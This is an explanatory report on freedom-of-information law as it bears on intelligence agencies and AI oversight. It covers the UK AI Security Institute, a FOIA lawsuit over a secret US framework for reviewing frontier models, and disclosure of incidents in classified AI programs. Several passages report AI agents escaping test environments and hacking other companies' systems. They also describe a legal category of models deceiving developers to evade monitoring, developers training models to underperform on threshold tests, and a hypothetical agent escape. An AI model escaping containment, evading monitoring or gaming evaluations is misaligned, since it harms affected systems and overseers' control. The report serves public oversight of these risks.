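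Canada's Access to Information Act covers both the Canadian Security Intelligence Service and the country's signals intelligence agency. Officials may withhold information if they could reasonably expect disclosure to injure international affairs, defence or efforts to detect hostile activities. The information commissioner can examine the records and order disclosure, and disputes can go to the Federal Court. Officials must withhold information that a foreign government shared in confidence, even if disclosure would cause no injury, unless that government agrees to its release or makes it public.

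New Zealand's Official Information Act 1982 also covers the country's two intelligence agencies. They may withhold information if disclosure would be likely to prejudice security or make other governments less willing to share secrets. Once they show this, they don't have to weigh the public interest. The ombudsman can normally read the papers and recommend release, and the recommendation becomes binding unless the cabinet overrides it. But if the prime minister certifies that release would harm security, the ombudsman can recommend only that the agency reconsider.

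### The Tshwane Principles

In June 2013 a group of 22 organisations and academic centres published the Global Principles on National Security and the Right to Information, known as the Tshwane Principles after the South African municipality where they completed the text. Governments are not bound by them, though the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe endorsed them that year. Their main recommendations on requests for information include:

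- The law should cover every public authority, including intelligence agencies.
- To withhold information, the government should have to show a real risk of significant harm that outweighs the public interest in disclosure.
- The fact that information came from a particular agency or a foreign government should not be enough to keep it secret.
- The government should never withhold information about gross human rights violations on national security grounds.
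- Officials should refuse to confirm or deny that information exists only if the answer itself would risk harm to a category of information that the law defines.
- People should get written reasons for a refusal and be able to take it to an independent reviewer who can see the information.

None of the five countries meets all of these standards. Britain and Australia fail the first, and section 23 also conflicts with the next two. Masking is hard to reconcile with the duty to give reasons. India comes closer on human rights but excludes most other information. Canada and New Zealand cover their agencies, but neither requires officials to weigh a security risk against the public interest. Britain has one of the broadest exclusions, but section 24 applies this more demanding test to the remaining information.

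### Do absolute exemptions save effort and protect allies?

An absolute exemption can save work. In a passage quoted in *Corderoy*, an earlier tribunal noted that treating a whole communication with a security body as exempt avoids a lot of detailed marking up. It also avoids the risk that the redactions themselves will reveal something. This argument is convincing for a file full of MI5 reports but less convincing in borderline cases, where British officials have spent years in litigation over what "relates to" means and how they may hide which section applies. New Zealand's agencies can limit the work in other ways, by refusing requests that need too much searching or by neither confirming nor denying that they hold the information.

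The argument about allies is weaker. New Zealand shares intelligence with the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia in the Five Eyes alliance. The New Zealand, American and Canadian laws all cover intelligence agencies, so only Britain and Australia exclude theirs completely. The United States did cut back the intelligence it gave New Zealand in the 1980s, but the reason was New Zealand's refusal to admit ships that might carry nuclear weapons, not its information law.

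This does not prove that openness is harmless, since an ally that withheld a report would not announce it, and New Zealand's law protects foreign secrets well. But Britain's qualified exemption has protected them too. In 2011 the First-tier Tribunal let the Ministry of Defence use section 24 to withhold a report on British officials' visit to an American uranium facility, partly because Britain might have lost American cooperation by releasing it.

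New Zealand's experience also shows how the public can benefit from the release of security files. In 2009 its security service gave Keith Locke, a member of parliament, the file it had kept on him since he was 11. Locke had requested it as personal information, and such requests now fall under a companion privacy law. The intelligence watchdog then recommended limits on files about sitting members. But agencies can also abuse their power to release information. In 2011 the service quickly gave a blogger documents that embarrassed the leader of the opposition, and in 2014 the watchdog found the documents incomplete and misleading.

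Britain could probably put its agencies under the Act without losing its allies' trust if it included a harm test and protected allies' information separately. Requesters would still get few operational secrets, but they would have a better chance of obtaining policies, spending records and old files.

### The UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute, which tests advanced AI models for dangerous capabilities, is subject to the Act because it is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), a public authority. The government's official record of the *AI Safety Institute*, its original name, lists DSIT as its parent. Kyle (2025), the technology secretary, wrote in February that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on risks such as cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. The name change did not add the institute to the security bodies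 listed in section 23.

DSIT has answered at least one request about the institute under the Act. In September 2024 someone asked about a conference the institute was holding in San Francisco. DSIT's *Response* (2024) explained how it chose the guests and when it might pay for travel, and withheld only the names of individual invitees, as personal data under section 40(2). The request was about administration. No tribunal seems to have ruled on how sections 23 and 24 apply to the institute's tests of AI models.

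Section 23 could cover some of that work. According to DSIT's *Secure AI infrastructure*, the institute has a joint research programme on protecting AI systems with the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ. Anything the centre supplies is absolutely exempt, and a paper the two write together may well relate to GCHQ. After *Corderoy*, DSIT should consider whether it can separate general material, such as an explanation of policy. For tests the institute ran alone, DSIT would need section 24 or another exemption, such as those for commercial interests and information received in confidence.

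DSIT has also used section 24 on other subjects. In a case from November 2025, it first withheld a whole report, then released a redacted version while the ICO was investigating. The ICO (2025) upheld the redactions. DSIT withheld information, on any subject, in 31.7% of requests in 2024 and 47.3% in 2025, according to official figures in *Right to know Whitehall becomes even more secretive under Labour* (2026), a post on the political blog Guido Fawkes.

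Parliament could have excluded the institute from the Act, as it did with the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a government body that funds ambitious research. People could still have requested information from the departments that dealt with the institute. *Government transparency hits new record low*, an article by the news site Democracy for Sale, reported that the site had won a legal battle to make the government disclose key documents about the agency.

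## The lawsuit over the secret US framework for reviewing frontier AI models

The US government reviews the most powerful AI models under a framework that it has shown to AI companies but not to the public. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government, requested the framework under FOIA in August 2026 and sued for it in September. On October 30 the government said it would withhold every page.

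### What Executive Order 14409 says

President Trump signed the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on June 2, 2026. Section 3 gave several departments 60 days to create a set of secret tests and a voluntary framework for AI developers.

The tests, which the order calls a "classified benchmarking process", measure the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models, such as how well they can break into computer systems. Officials must also set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides this after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and others.

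Under the framework, a developer can:

- ask the government whether a model under development is covered
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners"
- work with the government to choose the trusted partners that get early access

The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, so the public may wait longer. The order also states that nothing in section 3 authorises a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

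The order describes only the benchmarking as classified, but it doesn't require anyone to publish the framework. It also doesn't define "covered frontier model", as the Congressional Research Service noted in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (July 2026). The report warned that a voluntary review could miss dangerous models if major developers stayed out, the criteria were too narrow or 30 days was too short.

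### From the framework to the lawsuit

Officials finished the framework by the August 1 deadline. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) quotes an unnamed White House official who told Axios on August 3 that things being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The next day the White House went over the framework with invited companies. Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic attended, according to Fortune's *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026).

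Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) cites sources who said only companies taking part in the process would get the framework's details. The White House did not respond to a request for its reasons, according to Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns*. Some people in the industry worried that companies outside the meeting would not volunteer for a review they knew so little about.

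Most of what the public knows about the framework's contents comes from leaks, which Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026) summarises. According to these reports, the framework covers closed-source models (those whose developers do not release the underlying files) with advanced capabilities that could endanger national security. It apparently does not define either standard clearly. During the government's 30 days, the model would be kept in a high-security environment, and even the developer's employees would have limited access to it.

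The leaked definition may be broader than the order's. A model that was good at designing pathogens but bad at hacking could endanger national security without reaching the order's threshold, which is based on cyber capabilities. Outsiders can't tell which test the government applies without seeing the framework's text.

Protect Democracy sent its requests on August 7 to the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), the Office of Science and Technology Policy, the Treasury, and the Commerce Department's export control bureau. Its *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026) asked for the framework's text, its legal authority and the names of the companies involved. It also asked for the terms, participants and legal authority of GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse in which the government and companies coordinate the repair of software flaws. The White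 House had announced GOLD EAGLE in July under another part of the same order.

The group asked for expedited processing, which FOIA allows when a requester's main activity is informing the public and the matter is urgent. ONCD replied that it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources. Commerce and the Treasury missed the ten-day deadline for deciding whether to grant expedited processing.

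Protect Democracy sued all four offices on September 1 in the federal court in Washington. It argued that new models were passing through the secret review every few weeks, and that Congress would soon have to decide whether to renew a law that GOLD EAGLE depends on. In its motion, Protect Democracy (2026) asked the judge to order the offices to finish their searches by September 15 and hand over the records by September 30, along with a Vaughn index of anything withheld.

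The Office of Science and Technology Policy answered first, although it had told the group to resend its request and received it only on August 25. By mid-September it had released 132 pages. Marcus (2026) posted images of the first 20 in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* and wrote that nearly everything of interest was redacted, but gave no exact count. Readers could learn almost nothing except that Michael Kratsios, the office's director, and Ethan Klein, the US chief technology officer, were included in the conversation.

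On September 15 the two sides filed a joint report in which Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four categories:

- the framework's text
- records given to AI companies that set out the terms of GOLD EAGLE
- documents identifying the trusted partners
- records identifying the legal authority for the framework and GOLD EAGLE

The narrowed request no longer covered which AI companies were taking part in the reviews. Shortly before the request was narrowed, the group's lead counsel, Deana El-Mallawany, had told Marcus that she expected to agree on a production schedule. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the government then declined to produce key documents despite an agreement it had made in September. If that agreement covered only timing and scope, the government could still claim exemptions.

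### What the index reveals

ONCD sent the October 30 letter on behalf of all four offices. Protect Democracy posted it with the Vaughn index, and Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes both. The government found 30 records totaling 60 pages and claimed it could not reasonably separate out any part of them for release.

| Records | Pages | Date | Exemptions claimed |
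|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | July 31, 2026 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft executive order on AI security | 7 | May 24, 2026 | 5 |
| 28 messages to AI companies identifying trusted partners | 46 | June 25 to September 17, 2026 | 1, 3 and 4 |

The descriptions still give the public some information that the government had not volunteered:

- The framework is only seven pages long, so it probably contains little technical detail.
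- Officials were clearing trusted partners by June 25, five weeks before the date on the framework.
- They sent 28 messages in 12 weeks, or about one every three days. This does not reveal how many partners or models there were, since one message could name dozens of organisations.
- The government derived the partners from confidential customer lists that companies had submitted to ONCD. Developers apparently propose customers, and officials decide which ones may have early access.
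- One of the messages is a letter from the Commerce Department, so ONCD is not the only office that tells companies who has been cleared.
- The only record the government cited on legal authority is a draft executive order from nine days before Trump signed the final one. According to the index, it includes discussion of authorities between ONCD and the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel.
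- The index lists nothing described as terms for GOLD EAGLE, more than three months after the program's launch.

The entry on legal authority is the most surprising. Perhaps nobody wrote a separate legal analysis of the framework, and a voluntary program may not need much of one. But an analysis could exist in the files of the Justice Department, which Protect Democracy did not sue, or of the president's lawyers, whom FOIA does not cover. The published order doesn't clarify the legal basis, since it cites only the president's authority under the Constitution and the laws of the United States.

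### Will the exemptions hold up?

The government's claim that the framework is classified conflicts with the White House official's remark in August. According to the letter, disclosure could be expected to cause "grave damage to national security". The Commerce Department used the same phrase to justify withholding its records on a Chinese chipmaker, and the judge in that case made it give a better explanation.

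The August remark was an anonymous comment to a reporter, so it is unlikely to count as official acknowledgment, and officials may classify a document after someone has requested it if they follow a special procedure. A judge could still ask who classified the framework, and when. If it was already classified on August 4, the company employees who read it needed security clearances. If officials classified it later, they would have to explain why a document they had shown to several companies had become dangerous to release. The companies may also have seen a different version, since Fortune described the document at the meeting as a draft.

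Exemption 3 covers information that another statute protects, and the government cites the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 as that statute. The act protects information about cyber threats and defenses that companies share with the government. A company's report of a software flaw clearly fits, but rules that officials wrote themselves and a list of customers fit much less well.

Exemption 5, which covers internal advice and other privileged communications, is a strong ground for withholding the draft order, which apparently contains legal discussion. It is a weaker ground for a finished framework that officials have discussed with outside companies and may already be applying. A month before the letter, Judge Engelmayer had rejected two of the same privileges for the boat-strike memo because the Pentagon had treated it as working law. His ruling doesn't bind judges in Washington,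 but Protect Democracy can make the same argument.

The messages about trusted partners are a harder case for the requester. Companies usually keep their customer lists private, which is most of what Exemption 4 now requires, and a list of organisations with early access to a powerful hacking tool would also help a spy choose whom to attack. But these reasons apply only to the names, so the government could black those out and release the rest of each message, including the date, the model and any conditions on its use.

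Protect Democracy's best argument is therefore about segregability, the rule that an agency must release any non-exempt parts of a record that can reasonably be separated from the rest. The executive order already outlines the framework, including the 30-day period and the selection of trusted partners. It is hard to believe that seven pages on the same subject contain no sentence the government could release. A judge could check this more easily than in most cases about classified records, because reading all 60 pages in private would take only an hour or two.

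### Can the government apply secret rules to companies?

Protect Democracy calls the arrangement a "secret de facto regulatory regime". It argues that Congress can't oversee a program whose terms it hasn't seen, and that companies without early access can't find out why they lack it or apply for it. The group also suspects favoritism. Allen (2026) writes on the group's page about the case, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, that the administration has retaliated against AI companies before.

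The group's motion includes statements from people who say the secrecy is affecting their work. California state senator Josh Becker wrote that the legislature was considering AI standards that might overlap with the federal framework, and that it "cannot harmonize with what it cannot see". Griff Bohm, an investor in companies that check the safety of AI systems, wrote that investors can put a price on a burdensome rule but not on an unknowable one. Arthur Rothrock, who runs a litigation software company, wrote that about 100 organisations reportedly had early access to covered models, and that he couldn't find out whether his competitors were among them.

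These witnesses have their own interests, and investors always want more information about regulation. But Rothrock's complaint is hard to dismiss, because his company builds its product on other companies' models and never had a chance to accept or refuse the framework's terms.

The main argument on the government's side is that a voluntary framework is not law. Developers may decline to take part, and the order rules out mandatory licensing. On this view, the framework resembles the terms of a partnership, which the partners can keep private. Companies may also share more about unreleased models if they trust the government to keep the arrangement confidential.

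Critics doubt that the framework is voluntary, since the Commerce Department used export controls in June to force Anthropic to withdraw two models. A developer that refuses a review has to consider whether the government might do the same to it. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Conner, 2026) treats the framework as licensing in practice. Two groups that don't usually ask for more regulation of technology companies have also objected. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, made the same criticism to Semafor, and the libertarian Cato Institute (2026) argued that the secrecy contravenes the rule of law.

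FOIA also requires agencies to publish their general rules and policies in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, even if no one requests them. An agency generally may not use an unpublished rule or policy against someone who had no actual notice of it. The companies at the August 4 meeting had at least some notice, but Rothrock's company did not. This requirement would not guarantee publication of the framework, because the nine exemptions apply here too, and the government could argue that a voluntary program imposes nothing on anyone.

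Calling the reviews "voluntary" adequately addresses concerns about secrecy only for developers that agree to a review with full knowledge of the terms, not for everyone else the reviews affect. When officials decide which hospital, bank or software company gets a powerful model first, they give it an advantage over organisations that have not agreed to anything. The case for publishing is therefore strongest for the criteria used to choose trusted partners, even if the partners' names stay secret.

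### Would publication help attackers or let developers train to the test?

In its complaint, Protect Democracy limits its request to the framework's text, terms and selection criteria. It does not ask for the benchmarks or the threshold, which it describes as classified. This was sensible, because the case for secrecy is much stronger for the tests than for the material it requested.

A good test of hacking ability may contain realistic targets and methods that work. If the NSA published it, attackers could learn techniques from it and see which ones the government worries about most. Developers could also train their models on the test. Suppose a model is covered if it can break into six of ten test networks. A developer that knew the networks could train its model to fail on five of them and avoid a month's delay, even though the model was just as dangerous on any other network.

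This argument justifies hiding the ten networks, but not necessarily the rule that a model is covered after six break-ins. Officials could keep the test secret but publish the kinds of ability they test and the reasons for the threshold. Publishing the threshold carries some risk, because developers could aim to score just below it. But the order already allows officials to share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so some companies with a reason to game the tests may learn something about them anyway.

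In an August essay cited in Protect Democracy's memorandum, Jake Taylor, the founding director of the Commerce Department's AI testing center, called for public, standardised testing tools and argued that independent, trusted standards were worth the risk of disclosure. The center used to publish reports on its reviews of AI models. In June, administration officials told it to pause them while agencies carried out the new order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cited a Wall Street Journal report based on unnamed sources. The earlier reports are evidence that the government can describe a model's abilities without publishing the whole test.

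Others have proposed publishing the rules and keeping the details secret. In August, the Office of Senator Schiff's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) asked the administration for an unclassified explanation of its standards for restricting AI models, with a classified annex if necessary. In September, a group of advocates accepted in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) that the government might have to withhold parts of the framework, but insisted that it publish the standards, requirements and structure. The framework is seven pages long, so it should be easy to divide this way.

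### The case since October

The lawsuit has been fast by FOIA standards. Protect Democracy had an index 12 weeks after its first request, while Nick Turse waited nearly six years for a ruling on the Somalia drone strike. But so far Protect Democracy has received only descriptions of the records. On November 6, Bot Mutiny reported finding no ruling on the exemptions in the documents it had reviewed.

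If the group challenges the refusals, the government will normally have to defend them with sworn statements. If past cases are a guide, the judge will accept a plausible account of the harm, and may let the government submit a fuller one if the first lacks detail. The public's most realistic gain is a redacted copy of the framework. The draft order and the names of the trusted partners will probably stay secret. The benchmarks will stay secret whatever the judge decides, because nobody in this case has asked for them.

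## What the public could learn about capabilities, incidents and risk decisions in a classified AI program

OpenAI and Anthropic can describe their own models in public even when the government reviews them in secret. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). In a classified AI program, only officials and contractors who had signed nondisclosure agreements would know such a fact.

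In a classified AI program, a government agency builds, buys or runs an AI system and classifies the important facts about it. A military agency might run a model on its own computers to look for flaws in foreign networks. The agency can classify the test results because it owns them. A private lab's own research normally stays outside the classification system, but if the lab's model produced a new nuclear bomb design, the lab would be holding Restricted Data.

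If an agency bought a copy of a model that anyone can use, outsiders could test the public version and learn a good deal about the classified copy. They would not know what extra training the agency had given its copy or which networks that copy could reach.

### The unpublished cryptographic weaknesses

In July 2026 Anthropic researchers published two cryptographic attacks they had found with the company's Claude Mythos Preview model. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), one attack significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, and the other worked on a reduced version of AES, a widely used cipher. Publishing the attacks let other cryptographers check the work, and did little harm because neither affected any system in use.

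Later findings did affect systems in use, and neither the companies nor the government has published them. On December 2, the NSA and two other federal cyber offices announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of "some cryptography currently in use". The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat" but called for faster upgrades. Three days later, OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics while testing unreleased models. The government's new post-quantum standards rely on different mathematics and do not share these weaknesses. The companies are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

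The public therefore knows who found the weaknesses and what to do about them, but not which algorithms have them or how much an attack would cost. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA also told operators of sensitive government networks to remove several encryption methods it had not approved, but a method's inclusion on that list does not show that AI found a flaw in it.

VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, without naming any sources, that the companies had been talking privately with the government since the summer. They had reportedly not broken the encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. This sounds much more alarming than the official announcement, though the two accounts are compatible. Outsiders cannot tell how close the companies are to breaking it.

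Officials had a practical reason to speak up, because banks, hospitals and software companies have to replace the weak encryption themselves. A classified program could give officials a reason to stay silent, because a spy agency whose own model found the same weakness could use it to read foreign messages until someone else noticed. The government has an internal process for deciding whether to reveal software flaws it discovers. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) reported that agencies disclosed 39 of them in fiscal year 2023, but it did not publish the number they kept secret.

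The formal channels would add little. A requester could ask the NSA for the companies' reports under FOIA, but the agency could cite the secrecy statute that protected its dealings with Google. The requester's argument is somewhat stronger now that the NSA has officially acknowledged that AI companies disclosed discoveries, but the agency did not name any company or algorithm in its announcement. At most, the NSA might have to admit that it holds some records before withholding them.

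The same secrecy would hinder a mandatory declassification review (MDR). Under the 25-year rule, records from 2026 would be declassified automatically on December 31, 2051, but agencies can seek to exempt information whose release would impair US codes or codebreaking.

The companies may also become less free to talk. A Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, reports that the NSA is considering whether to require security clearances for sensitive cryptography work at AI companies and whether to require that the agency see any significant finding first. Reuters could not determine whether these would be formal requirements. Its unnamed sources said Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already paused such research at the NSA's request, though VandeHei found it unclear whether all three had.

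OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that the government was right to decide "who sees what when". Such control is reasonable for a weakness in encryption that people still use. But the proposed rules could make a private lab's discoveries about as secret as an agency's own, and the public would then lose its best source of information on what these models can do.

### When an agent gets out of its test environment

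In July 2026 OpenAI's models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI acknowledged in a report the next month that it could have reacted sooner to prevent the hack, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Anthropic also disclosed that its agents had left test environments and hacked other systems, Reuters reported in December.

In the Hugging Face case, the public learned in less than two months who the victim was, the month of the attack, and that OpenAI admitted responding slowly. OpenAI had reason to be candid because the victim was another company that could give its own account of the attack. In a classified program, the victim might discover an intrusion without learning that a government model had carried it out. If the victim guessed correctly and sued, the government could invoke the state secrets privilege, as it did in *Reynolds*.

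Intelligence agencies must keep the congressional intelligence committees informed of their activities, including significant failures. They have no comparable duty to tell the public.

Two states require private developers to report some incidents. Under California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, the developer of a frontier model must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to alert a suitable authority, such as the police. The law covers four kinds of incident:

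- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), changes them or steals them, and a person dies or suffers injury as a result.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The law sets the bar for catastrophe at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.
- The developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury.
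- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

SB 53 may not require a company to report that its model accidentally broke into another company's computers. The public therefore probably learned more from OpenAI's report on Hugging Face than it would have from the disclosures SB 53 requires.

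SB 53 also exempts the incident reports from California's public records law. From January 1, 2027, the emergency office must instead produce an annual summary that combines the incidents and does not identify the companies. The summary must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. If only one or two incidents occur in a year, the office may have very little left to publish.

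New York's RAISE Act takes effect on the same day and gives large developers 72 hours to report an incident to the state. The state's public records law already lets agencies withhold trade secrets and information whose release would endanger computer security, so requesters are unlikely to get full incident reports there either.

Neither law would do much about a classified federal program. States generally cannot regulate a federal agency's operations, and SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract. If a contractor's agent escaped from a secret Army network in California, the contract might forbid the contractor from reporting the escape to the state.

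### The order that withdrew two models

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not easily separate foreign users from American ones, so it shut off both models for everyone.

The public first heard the reasons from Anthropic. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern, and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a possible "jailbreak", a way around a model's safeguards. By Anthropic's account, the jailbreak essentially consisted of asking Fable to read a particular body of code and fix the flaws. The company argued that other companies' models could find the same minor flaws without any jailbreak. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down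 the problem, but the government published nothing that outsiders could compare with its account. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* noted that the order itself was also unpublished.

Bloomberg published the letter on June 16. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the department had relied partly on a rule about military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. But the department restricted foreigners everywhere and did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

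Two days later, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick for the missing explanation. In their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), they requested the criteria for the decision, its factual basis, and the technical evaluations behind it. They also asked whether other models had the same capability and who could decide to restore access.

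The department's later statements were much less specific. In a letter of June 26, it let Anthropic restore Mythos to selected organisations, citing "diversion risks" and unspecified commitments from the company, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fortune (2026) put the number of organisations at over 100. Lutnick then withdrew all the controls in a post on X that again referred to an evaluation of diversion risks, as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Both models were available again by July 1.

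Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House hearing in July that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model", S&P Global (2026) reported. No other department had formally reviewed it, and Kessler said that none had to. He would neither confirm nor deny a news report that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House about the models.

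Officials published a general reason for the order but no evidence that would let anyone judge it. A FOIA request is unlikely to produce that evidence. According to FindLaw, the export control statute bars the release of information submitted or obtained in connection with licence applications and enforcement, unless the commerce secretary finds that disclosure is in the national interest. In a ruling posted by Justia (1987), a federal appeals court let the department withhold even the names of companies licensed to export to the Soviet Union. The statute applies more clearly to what Anthropic sent the department than to the department's own analysis, which officials would probably withhold as classified or as internal advice.

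A lawsuit against the order might not produce the evidence either. At least one company sued on June 23, but Congress has exempted most export control decisions from ordinary judicial review, in which an agency must show the court the record behind its decision.

Even this limited information came out because the order went to a private company that was accountable to its customers. Inside a classified program, the equivalent would be a memo from one official to another about whether to keep running a model, and nobody would have to announce that the model had stopped.

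### A serious incident in January 2027

Suppose that on January 12, 2027, an AI agent in a secret military program gets out of its test network and enters the computers of a private water company. Staff take nine hours to stop it. On January 29 they finish a 40-page incident report and a separate set of the model's test scores, and a senior official signs a two-page memo approving a restart. All three documents are classified Secret. On February 1 a newspaper, citing unnamed officials, outlines the story. People outside the program know to ask for the documents only because of this leak, and a researcher requests them the same day.

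If the researcher uses FOIA and the agency receives the request that day, the agency has 20 working days to respond, until March 2, or until March 16 with the ten-day extension. It would probably refuse to confirm or deny that the documents exist, which it can do even after a leak. The researcher could then appeal and sue. A ruling might come in 2028 or, at the pace of Nick Turse's case about the Somalia drone strike, around the end of 2032.

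The researcher's chances would improve if the Pentagon officially acknowledged the incident. It would then normally have to supply a Vaughn index, which lists the withheld documents and the reason for withholding each one. If the index gave dates, the public could see that the official approved the restart the same day staff finished the report, even if every page of the documents stayed secret.

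If the researcher chooses MDR instead, the agency has until February 1, 2028, to decide. Under the assumptions used to calculate the Air Force historian's minimum wait of 820 days, the earliest release after an appeal would be May 1, 2029. A wait of 11 or 12 years, until 2038 or 2039, is more realistic. By then the appeals panel might well release part of the incident report.

The 25-year rule would declassify all three documents on December 31, 2052, if the government had decided to keep them permanently and the agency had not filed them in a block with newer records. The agent's prompts and activity logs might no longer exist by then, because agencies can destroy some AI records within months.

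A model from 2027 should be obsolete by 2052, so the agency would struggle to justify protecting its test scores as state-of-the-art technology. It would have a better argument if the incident report revealed an intelligence method or a weakness in a system still in use. With the panel's approval, it could keep that information secret until December 31, 2077, about 50 years after the incident.

| Channel | Likely date | Test scores | Incident report | Memo approving the restart |
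|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOIA request | March 2027 at the earliest, often years later | Nothing | Refusal to confirm or deny | Refusal to confirm or deny |
| FOIA lawsuit | 2028 to 2032 | At most a line in a Vaughn index | Date and length, if officials have acknowledged the incident | Date and length, on the same condition |
| MDR and appeal | 2029 at the earliest, more likely 2038 or 2039 | Little if the system is still in use | Possibly a redacted version | Possibly a redacted version |
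| Annual classification statistics | Mid-2028 | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| 25-year rule | December 31, 2052 | Probably most of them | Much of it, unless exempt | Probably most of it |
| Exemption up to 50 years | December 31, 2077 | Nearly all | Nearly all | Nearly all |

These predictions assume ordinary secrecy. If even the program's existence were classified, the agency would be much less likely to admit the incident, and the researcher might never get an index. A president could release everything in a week, but would have little reason to do so if the incident were embarrassing.

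### What Congress could require

Congress could give the public much earlier information without releasing any of the three documents. A law modelled on the reporting rules for surveillance could require each agency to report:

- how many times an AI system left its approved environment, damaged something or evaded monitoring, sorted by severity
- how many tests officials halted for safety reasons, and how many they later resumed
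- how many times officials overruled a safety evaluator who had recommended stopping
- the unclassified criteria for halting a system, and the rank of the official who may approve a restart
- a short, dated summary of every serious incident within 180 days

The summary of the January incident would be due by July 11, 2027. It could disclose that early in the year an AI system under test entered a private company's network without permission, that staff stopped it within a day, and that testing resumed after a review. It would omit the model, the target and the method of escape. Voters would still learn about the incident 25 years earlier than under the automatic rule, in time to act on it.

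Counts would also be useful for models that the government reviews. VandeHei reported that the administration had rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, but outsiders cannot tell how many there were or whether the decisions were justified.

Three major proposals to regulate advanced AI were before Congress in early December 2026. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, while the MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies.

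These powers would inform officials more than voters. An evaluator inside a company could learn about every escaped agent and report them all in a classified document. None of these powers would make an agency publish incidents from its own secret programs, about which the public has the fewest other sources. Congress could add that duty to any of the three proposals, and it would be sensible to have inspectors general check the figures.

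### Would the figures be safe, clear and honest?

Officials could object that even publishing the number of AI incidents would reveal capabilities. There might be only two or three incidents a year, far fewer than the number of surveillance targets. If an agency's total rose from two to nine just after it opened a new computing center, a foreign intelligence service could guess that the agency had begun testing more capable AI agents there. Publishing one total for the whole government would hide most such changes, and agencies with very few incidents could report a range, such as zero to four.

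Publishing the criteria needs more care. If an agency revealed that its AI agents shut down after ten minutes without contact with their operators, an enemy would know how long to jam the signal. The agency should keep such numbers in a classified annex, but it could still disclose that its agents have a shutdown rule and that an independent team tests it.

Incident counts can also mislead. If an agency reports four incidents in 1,000 tests one year and eight in 4,000 the next, the number of incidents has doubled but the rate has halved. The agency should therefore publish the number of tests as well. Better monitoring can also raise the count even if the program is no more dangerous, which the agency could explain in a sentence.

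The December warning about encryption shows how partial disclosure can confuse people. In *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, Geller (2026) reported that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. The Reuters story linked the announcement to a sharp fall in bitcoin's price. But if officials had said nothing, companies would have had less time to replace weak encryption, and news of the research pauses had already begun to leak. Officials might have caused less alarm by explaining more clearly what the discoveries did not affect.

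The hardest problem is that officials who want a low incident count can call an escape a "configuration error" or a halted test a "scheduled pause". The total depends on how an incident is defined, as it does for nuclear weapons accidents. Congress would have to define an incident by what happened, such as an agent reaching a computer outside its approved network, rather than by how serious officials thought it was.

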